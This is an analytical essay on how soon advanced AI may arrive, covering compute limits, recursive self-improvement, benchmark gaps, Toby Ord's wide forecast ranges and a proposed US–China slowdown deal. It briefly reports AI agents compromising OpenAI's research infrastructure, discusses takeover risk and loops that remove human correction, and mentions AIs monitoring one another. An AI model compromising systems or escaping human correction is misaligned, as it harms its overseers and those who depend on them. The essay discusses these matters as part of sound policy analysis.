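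Companies can beat these figures. Elon Musk's xAI built a data centre for more than 100,000 chips in 122 days, a job that typically takes one to two years, and Epoch AI accepts that a government crash programme could shorten the process further. A laboratory can also keep its training runs growing for a year or two by diverting chips from other uses.

Lead times are a good reason to distrust any forecast that depends on compute growing at its recent pace into the 2030s. They are a weaker reason to distrust the forecasts of November 2026, which depend on companies speeding up research with chips they already have or will soon receive. A shortage of new chip plants would stop that speedup only if researchers ran out of computing power for their experiments.

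### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the slowest steps come after the technology exists. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations restructure around it.

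Each stage has its own speed limit, and the authors expect the whole sequence to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods, a generation or more after the motors went on sale.

This view is about how quickly AI affects the world, so it could still hold after a good deal of surprising technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to intervene and makes the speed of development less worrying. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what an AI system can do come from the access people grant it and the institutions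 it has to work through, and it can't remove those limits by redesigning its own software. They reject a fast takeoff and decline to forecast what follows a slow one. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for treating technology and society separately is *What 2026 looks like*, written in 2021 by Kokotajlo, an opponent of their view. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded.

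The claim that risk begins with deployment is harder to accept. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. This happened without any hospital or bank having to adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company deploys a model as soon as its own staff put it to work. That is fair, but internal deployment can come long before public deployment, when hardly anyone outside the company can intervene.

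### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its research tasks, and some readers took it as a sign that superintelligence was near. Narayanan answered that people were treating six things as one: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. In Narayanan's view, each can happen without the next. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 reasoning that machines able to design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion.

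Evidence from inside OpenAI supports the early breaks in the chain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that in mid-August the research staff used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of their own. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents also did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

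Narayanan expects something like this to last even if AI can do every task that anyone can specify. Some essential work falls between those tasks and is hard to describe, and he expects people to end up doing it. On Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero.

AI now writes nearly all the code at a number of software companies. They ship software moderately faster and still need engineers, though many people expected output to explode and engineers to lose their jobs. The companies also can't clearly show that their users are better off. Narayanan sees a similar pattern in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. If everyone consults the same few models, their ideas may also grow more alike.

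The chain is weakest in the middle. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that a company can speed up a lot without automating the whole process. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes the heading "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and its next finding is that humans remain involved although AI is automating some components. Both results could be right if Anthropic is ahead or uses its models differently. However, Google assessed itself, while Anthropic let outsiders assess it.

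AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before and then held steady. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to models that reason step by step. Since the first of those models appeared that September, Epoch AI has recorded a steady rise of 14 points a year. Anthropic's pace may also hold steady after its doubling. The difference is that AI itself seems to have caused most of the latest speed-up, so it could lead to further gains.

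### How strong the feedback would have to be

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam tried to measure that feedback in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He concluded that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

A simple model shows what that means. Suppose every 1 per cent improvement in AI leads, through better research, to a further improvement of r per cent, which leads to another, and so on. The total is

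1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is below 1

The extra gains fade away unless r is at least 1, in which case the process can continue without any outside push. If the current loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only about 11 to 25 per cent to progress.

METR's later result looks stronger. In this model, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI corresponds to an r of about 0.4, two to four times Naam's range but less than half the value required for an explosion. The comparison is rough because a one-off boost from a good new tool could produce the same speed-up, and because r may change. The AI Futures Project expects r to rise as AI takes over more of the research.

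Other sceptics expect it to fall. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow as companies use more agents and chips on a problem, with more and more of the effort lost or repeated. It borrows the term *complexity brake* from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, found that the main philosophical defences of an explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. That is a good reason to ask for measurements, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

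### Benchmarks and the working day

Naam returned to the subject on 21 November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compared the length of task AI should be able to complete, based on benchmarks, with the length it completes in real research at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot those two figures by factors of 111 and 114.

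For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours. The implied figures for reliable, unaided research work are much shorter, at about twelve minutes at OpenAI (a 133-fold difference) and nine minutes at Google (177-fold).

The 26.7 hours come from converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizons, not from a METR measurement, and the conversion may overestimate the horizons. METR's measurement in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, which would have grown to about six hours by September if it doubled every four months. Even the May figure is more than 15 times as long as twelve minutes, so the gap is large with any of these figures.

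The choice of an 80 per cent success rate also makes a big difference. Naam's OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from the same release that agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. So the task length is hours at a success rate of about 50 per cent, but minutes at 80 per cent. The type of work matters too, since agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

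A system that succeeds half the time is very useful to a researcher who can quickly check the output and discard the failures, but much less useful when nobody is checking. A project with ten steps, each of which succeeds 80 per cent of the time, finishes without a mistake about once in nine attempts. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence against AI running a laboratory by itself than against AI making human staff much faster. Some real research tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam takes up, and benchmarks seldom include such tasks.

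A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take AI 20 months at one doubling every four months, so it need not mean decades of delay. The case for a long delay depends on how fast the workplace figure is growing. Naam says that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company is too little to plan on, but if the slow growth continues for another year or two, it will be some of the best evidence the sceptics have.

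Tests of other kinds of work give a less extreme picture. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The two best models scored 65 per cent on average. When a colleague had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Later data also suggest faster progress relative to the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised their estimate in July from about 65 to about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace.

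Naam wants companies to compete to publish this sort of evidence. He praises OpenAI and, to a lesser degree, Google, and criticises Anthropic for withholding comparable data. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's agents are much better than OpenAI's or whether its benchmarks overstate their ability in the same way. Anthropic could do much to settle this by publishing its agents' success rates on internal research tasks, by length of task.

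### The argument from missing ideas

A different group of sceptics thinks that more chips and more practice will not be enough, because researchers haven't yet discovered something basic about how minds learn and create. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes this argument in the essay *Views on when AGI comes*. Benson-Tilsen says that when a language model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people should conclude that the task needed less of it than they thought, and not only that the model has more.

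AI has now solved serious open problems in mathematics, so the case for a long timeline can no longer rest on the once-respectable claim that language models can only recombine what people have already written. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane. In July an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had struggled with for 87 years, and Asia Times reported that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, used AI to help understand the solution.

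Benson-Tilsen's version survives, but it is hard to test, because a defender can say of any AI achievement that it didn't need the missing idea. The argument needs a test chosen in advance, such as Hassabis's general-relativity test, which a system could hardly pass by repeating its sources. The argument is also a poor guide to dates, because nobody knows how many ideas are missing, and one could be found next month, perhaps by an AI. It justifies a long tail of late dates in a forecast better than it justifies a median in the 2040s.

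Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, suggests more concretely what AI lacks, and so gives a reason for Tadepalli's doubt that automated researchers would quickly master other fields. Reed argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that most of the problems that matter come only from slow, expensive contact with the real world. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can generate problems and check answers by itself. If Reed is right, general superintelligence has to wait for AI to spread through the economy, and the slow stages that Narayanan and Kapoor describe limit the technology itself.

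### Research can speed up while the economy waits

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, used to hold a similar view. Reed's essay credits Patel with the idea that an intelligence explosion would need broad deployment, and earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. Patel thinks automated research will then produce so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

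Watching AI advance in fields where it can check its own answers, and asking what that implies for AI research, changed Patel's mind. AI research only partly resembles those fields. A researcher can measure, often quickly, whether a new training method lowers the error rate, but has no such measure for whether a line of work is worth two years of a laboratory's time. OpenAI's records show agents doing a lot of work that can be measured this way and very little judging of which lines of work are worthwhile.

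Patel's scenario avoids the main obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because an AI company is its own first customer. It needs no medical licence or procurement contract to use its own model, and its staff already know how the tool works. OpenAI's research staff took about eight months to make a change that might take a hospital ten years. At the start of 2026, the median researcher there, ranked by agent use, made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day.

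Slow adoption of AI can still hold laboratories back in two ways. Epoch AI argues that it leads to disappointing revenue, which makes investors hesitate to pay for the next round of data centres. Reed argues that it limits what AI can learn from real work. Investor hesitation would slow a takeoff that needs many more chips, but it works over several years and would hardly affect an intelligence explosion that finished within one. The limit on learning could stop an explosion inside a data centre from ever reaching general superintelligence. Nobody has tested this yet, because nobody has an automated researcher of the kind Patel describes.

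The normal-technology view gives good reason to expect decades before AI transforms the economy, but without support from Reed's argument or Naam's data, it gives much less reason to expect decades before a company loses control of what it is building. For anyone estimating how much time is left to coordinate, this distinction matters more than the dates. A minister could agree with everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories and still have only two years to act, if the point of no return is reached inside a laboratory.

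Even if takeoff is decades away, the outcome may not be gentle. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's first essay, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that safety discussions should depend on whether one occurs.

### The loop as a target for regulation

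Narayanan is sceptical but does not recommend waiting. Narayanan writes that people need not supervise every task, as long as they can understand and correct what AI is doing at enough points in the process. Full recursive self-improvement, a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people, could remove those points. Narayanan therefore considers regulating that loop more important and more tractable than limiting compute or banning superintelligence.

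OpenAI has similarly said that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely. It also wants governments to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards such self-improvement. At the same time, it aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

A rule against closing the loop would need a definition of human involvement that a company could not satisfy by having someone click "approve". A possible starting point is the share of long tasks that need intervention, which OpenAI already publishes, but that share would fall as models improved even if supervision stayed careful. Writing a good definition may take a year or more, and if Patel is right, a legislature that starts in 2028 will be too late. Sceptics who expect the loop to stay open for decades lose little by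 starting now, because the rule would forbid nothing they think companies are about to do.

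## The view that the date is unknown and plans must cover the whole range

In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to settle on either short or long timelines. He thinks people who have to plan now should spread their probability over many decades and look for plans that do well across that whole range.

Ord's own forecast is for *transformative AI*, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038. The 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred, so Ord thinks transformative AI is as likely to arrive before early 2029 as after 2126. Ord gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

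Ord chose this milestone because most plans need to produce results before AI changes the world that dramatically, which puts it close to the point of no return. The definition is vague, and its two parts could be met years apart. A more precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99 per cent of remote jobs, would be easier to check. But planners would then need a second forecast of the time between that milestone and their real deadline, and much of the argument would be about the last few jobs.

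### Why the range should be wide

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that nearly all the experts outside it are wrong, even though each side in a dispute between equals is wrong about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

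Second, many of these experts have wide distributions themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to do 99 per cent of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same shape and overlapped considerably. Ord thinks averaging them would be a reasonable approach for a planner. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI summarised the same year, every 80 per cent interval was at least fifty years wide.

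METR's report on Anthropic came out after Ord's essay and is a fair test of it. The report changed the AI Futures Project's views much more than Tadepalli's or Davidson's, so the disagreement remained even after the best new evidence in years.

The argument from disagreement is weaker if some experts have a better record than others. Todd found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. That supports moving Ord's whole curve earlier, perhaps by several years, but not narrowing it.

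Planners can still use a wide distribution. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 28 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent for the next term, 13 per cent for the one after and 24 per cent for some later time. By this forecast, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

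### Choosing a convenient date, or waiting for a certain one

Ord warns policymakers not to pick whichever date suits their existing plans just because experts consider anything from three to a hundred years credible. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because experts consider that credible too, when the mayor has to prepare for both possibilities.

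The other mistake is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks they are very unlikely to agree before the events arrive, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. In the slack formula, waiting for certainty makes the recognition stage about as long as the window, which leaves no time to negotiate or build anything.

Geoffrey Irving has made the same case from the technical side. He was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and now holds the same post at Resolution, a research nonprofit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME on 3 October, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, and wrote that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He does not claim the figure is precise. It reflects that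 several of the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved, and he expects them to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. He wants developers to pause now.

In an 80,000 Hours interview with Tom Reed (2026), recorded in June, Irving explained why the answers will come so late. All the evidence on whether safety methods work comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. Irving expects a "phase shift" when models become better than the people supervising them, and no experiment on today's models can show how models will behave after that shift.

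He gave an example from DeepMind in about 2022. His team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things, and it did this fairly well. They then trained it to write poetry. It still answered factual questions without saying racist things, but it would readily write horrible racist poems, because the earlier training had not carried over to the new kind of task. Developers could correct Sparrow, but a similar failure in a superintelligence might be irreversible. If a new model is merely weak, its developer can always try again.

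The 50 per cent figure adds little to this argument. Someone equally struck by the open questions could have written 20 or 80 per cent, and a pause could be justified at much lower odds than Irving's. His reason for expecting the decisive evidence to come late is more important, and it applies on any timeline. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but readily accepts that it could take 10 to 20. Even if it takes 20, the best test of whether people can control it will come only at the end.

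Waiting brings some information. METR's report changed several forecasts within days, and future reports may do the same. A government can therefore start the slow parts of a plan today and decide later how far to take them.

### The world of 2035

If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect the world to be broadly similar to today's, with the same president, leading companies and main technologies. A plan written for today's circumstances would still roughly fit.

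That is much less likely in 2035. The United States will have held two more presidential elections. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models, and nine more years could change the technology as much again. A financial crash might have wiped out the companies that are now ahead. American limits on chip exports would have been in place for 13 years, giving China time and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. China might also have invaded Taiwan, cutting the West off from its biggest source of chips. Unemployment could be above 10 per cent, with voters demanding rules that no legislature would consider now.

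People who warn about AI risk might also have lost their influence, if their earlier alarms had come to nothing. Ord's practical advice follows from these possibilities:

- take more interest in approaches that couldn't work in the world as it is
- rely less on plans tailored to today's companies and politicians
- don't compromise your values to please whoever happens to be in power
- avoid statements that will look foolish if AI takes longer
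- spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead

This advice is easy to follow for someone founding a research field, but harder for someone trying to get OpenAI to secure its systems by next summer, who needs to know exactly who is in charge there.

### What a slow project is worth

Many of the most valuable projects take years to pay off. Let V be the value of a project if it finishes in time, L its lead time and N, as before, the time until the point of no return. If the project is worth nothing unless it finishes in time, then:

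expected value = V × P(N > L)

Here P(N > L) is the chance that the window stays open long enough. Ord's example is a book that takes about five years to have an effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait another year or more for it to influence anybody. Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would have with no deadline.

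The same calculation is possible for other lead times and for a forecast centred on 2027:

| Lead time | Chance that the window stays open, on Ord's numbers | The same, on a forecast centred on 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | About 97% | 35–65% |
| Five years | 80% | 18–33% |
| Ten years | About 57% | 10–19% |

Ord's one-year and ten-year figures come from a smooth curve through his published points. The last column treats the arrival of TED-AI as the point of no return. Its first entry comes from the 35 to 65 per cent chance that Lifland and colleagues give to TED-AI arriving before 2028. The other two entries assume that the probability left after 2027 is spread over later years as in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast. In that older forecast, a window still open at the end of 2027 had about an even chance of lasting until the end of 2031 and a 29 per cent chance of lasting until the end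 of 2036.

The two columns often lead to the same choice, even though they look very different. On Ord's numbers, a five-year project beats a one-year project if its payoff is at least 1.2 times as large, and a ten-year project needs a payoff 1.7 times as large. On the forecast centred on 2027, the required payoffs are about 2 and 3.4 times as large. The chance of getting through 2027 doesn't affect these comparisons, because every project in the table has to get through 2027.

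The two sides should therefore disagree about a five-year project only if its payoff is between 1.2 and 2 times that of the best one-year alternative. Both should choose the project if its payoff is above that range and reject it if below. The upper limit depends on the borrowed tail, though. Someone who thinks an automated researcher in 2027 would almost certainly produce TED-AI by 2029 should give slow projects a much smaller chance.

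Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so a 20 per cent cut in its value seldom changes the ranking. If the option that would be best without a deadline takes five to ten years to pay off, Ord guesses that it would still be the best about half the time once the deadline is taken into account. Ord's slow options include writing books, founding a research field, completing a PhD, building a movement and rising through the ranks of a government department.

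Two projects from Ord's own career show how much slow work can achieve. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, through which more than 10,000 people have since pledged part of their income to charity. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity, fearing that AGI was too close, and now meets people working on those risks who say the book inspired them. These successes are weak evidence about the chance of being too late, since anyone looking back today does so from a world in which time did not run out.

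### Which kinds of work to do first

Lead time is only one reason why the timing of work matters. In July 2014, Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked what people should do early and what they should leave until later. (An *existential risk* is a threat of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.)

The main reason to wait is what Ord calls *nearsightedness*. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making one type of AI safe may find that the danger comes from another type, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

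Other effects favour starting early:

- *Course setting* means working out which direction to take. It is easier to redirect a movement before it has trained hundreds of specialists for the wrong task.
- *Self-improvement* means gaining lasting abilities at little upkeep, such as a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation. The sooner people gain them, the longer they can use them.
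- *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting grows faster until the most easily persuaded people have joined, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours later.

Ord was less sure about a further effect, *serial depth*. Some research has to be done in order, just as builders have to finish a skyscraper's ninth floor before starting the tenth, so adding staff at the last moment won't save much time. But Ord's examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

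When Ord wrote his essay in 2014, the experts he relied on expected human-level AI in about 2040 or 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended spending the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most of the direct research until afterwards. That decade is over, and by the same logic a median of 2038 justifies considerably more direct work than he advised then, even for someone who rejects every forecast for 2027.

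The division is less clean in practice, as readers noticed early on. One commented on the Global Priorities Project's copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that a movement needs some interesting research to attract people, and that trying to solve a problem teaches things that planning can't. Ord had already accepted part of this argument, that early research can help with course setting and recruitment even if its results are soon out of date. Twelve years later the forum's curator revived the post and asked whether the movement should have put more into growth and less into research. The few people who explained their votes did not settle the question, which is hard to answer because nobody can see how a larger movement that had produced less research would have fared.

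Funders face the same choice. Earlier work had advised patient philanthropists to invest now so that they could spend more later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* reconsidered this advice given the risk that AI would arrive in under ten years, and concluded that funders should probably be spending more now.

### A model of early and late risks

A second question is which scenario to work on. In 2015, most people thought AI was much more likely to come late than soon. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) showed why that may not be a good reason to prepare for the late case. Many other people will have time to work on the problem if AI comes late, but only those already working on it can help if it comes soon.

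The model compares two problems. S is the problem of making AI safe if human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and L is the same problem if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. For either problem X, the value of a little extra work is

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

where p(X) is the probability of having to face the problem and m(X) is the chance that the extra work solves it. Nobody knows how hard either problem is. Cotton-Barratt therefore assumes that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so the benefit of one more unit is proportional to one divided by the total. Let r(X) be all the relevant work that people will do on the problem before the deadline, and let n(X) measure how relevant work done today will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness. Then m(X) is proportional to n(X) / r(X), and

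v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median for the first ratio was 0.22, meaning early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI. Their medians for the other two were 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so a little extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as the same work on the late one, even though the early problem would probably never arise.

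This version assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. A second version assumes the opposite, that effort on each problem grows exponentially from whatever people have done so far. Adding 1 per cent to the total today then keeps it 1 per cent higher for ever, and the date of the deadline drops out. What matters is how large a share one more unit adds. With h(X) for the work already done:

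v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimate for the last ratio was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 and makes the late problem the better choice by about half. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early AI.

"Weakly" is the right word, because the researchers' individual answers varied so much. In the first version, the ratio ranges from about 0.1 when the lowest answers are combined to about 150 when the highest are. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for producing an answer.

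Ord's 2026 forecast supplies newer probabilities. If we set the dividing line at five years and ignore everything after a century, the early case has a probability of 20 per cent and the late case 70 per cent, a ratio of 0.29. If work done today is equally relevant to both, direct work on the early case is worth more as long as the late case will attract at least 3.5 times as much total effort. That is easy to believe, because if yearly effort grows by 10 per cent a year, the total over 15 years is more than five times the total over five years, and with growth of 25 per cent it is about thirteen times.

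The second version leads to a different answer today. Ord suspects that AI safety professionals already put most of their effort into short windows. If so, h(L) is smaller than h(S), and building up the neglected late-window projects is worth at least three and a half times as much as adding to the early ones. A person can consistently accept both results by favouring the early case when doing direct work and the late case when starting projects that grow.

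### Whether most people should focus on short windows

Some people who replied to Ord agreed that the distribution should be wide, but said that most people should still work on short windows because their efforts have more *leverage* there, meaning more effect if that scenario happens. Cotton-Barratt's point is that fewer people have prepared for such a world. The risk is also higher, so there is more to reduce. The work is easier to target because less will have changed, and people tend to think more clearly about a concrete situation close at hand. One critic added that preparations for a short window usually remain useful in a long one, while the reverse is less often true.

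Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, replies to this line of argument. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It accepts that takeover risk is higher and more neglected in the 2027 world, but adds that longer timelines leave more time to gather money and people and to understand the problem.

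The benefit of preventing a takeover depends on when AI research becomes fully automated, because it equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that follows. In the same note, Forethought estimates that this future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more if full automation happens in 2035 than if it happens in 2027, because a very fast transition makes it more likely that a handful of people end up with most of the power. The 2035 future is also estimated to be worth 55 to 90 per cent more than the 2045 one, because a very slow transition gives authoritarian governments more influence. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

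Researchers and officials who already know the field can plausibly manage that, and the note advises them to concentrate on short windows. But funders would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year and much easier over a decade, especially if they can eventually pay for AI researchers that are safe to employ. Overall, the note concludes that efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage in windows of 2 to 10 years. It favours windows of more than ten years for work on making a future without a takeover go better, for example by preventing coups.

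These percentages depend on debatable judgments about how bad concentrated power or Chinese leadership would be, and a reader with different politics could reverse the order of 2035 and 2045. The distinction between people and money is easier to defend, since it assumes only that organisations take time to grow.

### Gambles that pay only if the window is short

The case against focusing on short windows is strongest for projects that do harm if the window turns out to be long. Suppose a group founds a company to build frontier AI more carefully than its rivals, because it thinks somebody will build it within three years anyway. If AI is actually 15 years away, the group has added another competitor to the race and may have shortened the window for everyone. A campaign that stakes its reputation on 2027 carries a similar risk. People who plan around a single early date overlook these harms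 because they don't consider a long window.

The size of the disagreement becomes clear if both kinds of project go into one formula. Let p be the chance that the window closes within five years. Let t be what a short-window project is worth in a long window, as a share of what a good long-window project would be worth there, and assume that the long-window project achieves nothing in a short one. The short-window project is then the better choice if its leverage in a short window, on the same scale, is greater than

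(1 − p) × (1 − t) / p

One critic of Ord put the chance that AI research is fully automated within five years at 50 per cent, against Ord's 20 per cent for transformative AI. The forecast centred on 2027 implies about 75 per cent for TED-AI. The leverage required is:

| Chance that the window closes within five years | If the project keeps half its value in a long window | If it is worth nothing there | If it does harm there (t = −0.5) |
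|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 50% (Ord's critic) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 75% (forecast centred on 2027) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of four, but some of that gap may arise because Ord and the critic forecast different events. Full automation of AI research could come several years before AI that could take over the world. The critic also gives other experts' later dates little weight, while Ord's argument depends on giving them a lot.

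The differences between the columns matter as much as those between the rows. Protecting a laboratory against theft keeps much of its value in a long window, and because so few people work on it, a leverage of 2 is quite plausible. That would make it a good choice even on Ord's numbers. A gamble that does harm in a long window needs a leverage of 6 to be worth taking on those numbers, but only 0.5 on the forecast centred on 2027. People who disagree about the date can therefore work together on security, but they will disagree about whether to take such gambles.

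Ord gives different audiences different advice on *hedging*, which here means giving short windows somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, universities and charities in general hedge too little. AI safety professionals already hedge a lot and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date, although Ord admits that nobody has a full picture of what they are all working on.

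A single person can't hedge very well. Half a PhD and half an emergency campaign may be worth less than either one completed, so individuals often do better to pick a date and work towards it. Funders and governments can support people doing either kind of work, so they are mainly responsible for covering the whole range. A funder who believed Ord's curve could pay for laboratory security this year and still train a generation of treaty inspectors. There is a 43 per cent chance that the inspectors would need ten years and not get them, a risk governments routinely accept when they order a warship.

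## The view that governments should create the missing decades by slowing development

A government that needs ten years to train its inspectors has a 43 per cent chance of running out of time if nobody changes how fast AI develops. Some people think governments should slow AI development, and so choose how long they have to coordinate instead of trying to forecast it. Most people with this view expect superintelligence within a few years by default and want states to agree on a later date.

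The most detailed proposal is *Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. *AI 2040*, the group's announcement, describes a world in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act decisively and delay it until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, "not a prediction". The blog Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without fearing that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

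### How Plan A would gain ten years

In the scenario, little changes at first. The AI systems of 2027 and 2028 are more capable and more profitable than today's, but they still cannot automate programming without human help. Even so, AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 election, and the winner has to choose a policy. Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author, went through the choices in an interview recorded in late July, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

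- *Plan D* is the default, in which companies race to automate their own research.
- *Plan C* uses up America's lead over China on safety precautions, which can buy a few months at most.
- *Plan B* adds sabotage of Chinese AI, so that the lead lasts longer.
- *Plan S* shuts down frontier development altogether.
- *Plan A* is a verified deal with China to go more slowly.

The group wrote a short scenario for each of the first three, and in all of them talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance. Plan A therefore starts with mutual inspection. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains the opening moves. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make. They then trace the existing chips, of which the group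 thinks they could find 98.5 per cent, and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* and the Kokotajlo interview together give this timetable:

1. In 2029 the deal takes effect, and frontier development stops for about six months while inspectors and equipment move into place.
2. In the early 2030s companies train new models again, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. The companies have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private.
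3. In the mid-2030s development stops a second time, at Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Very large numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them.
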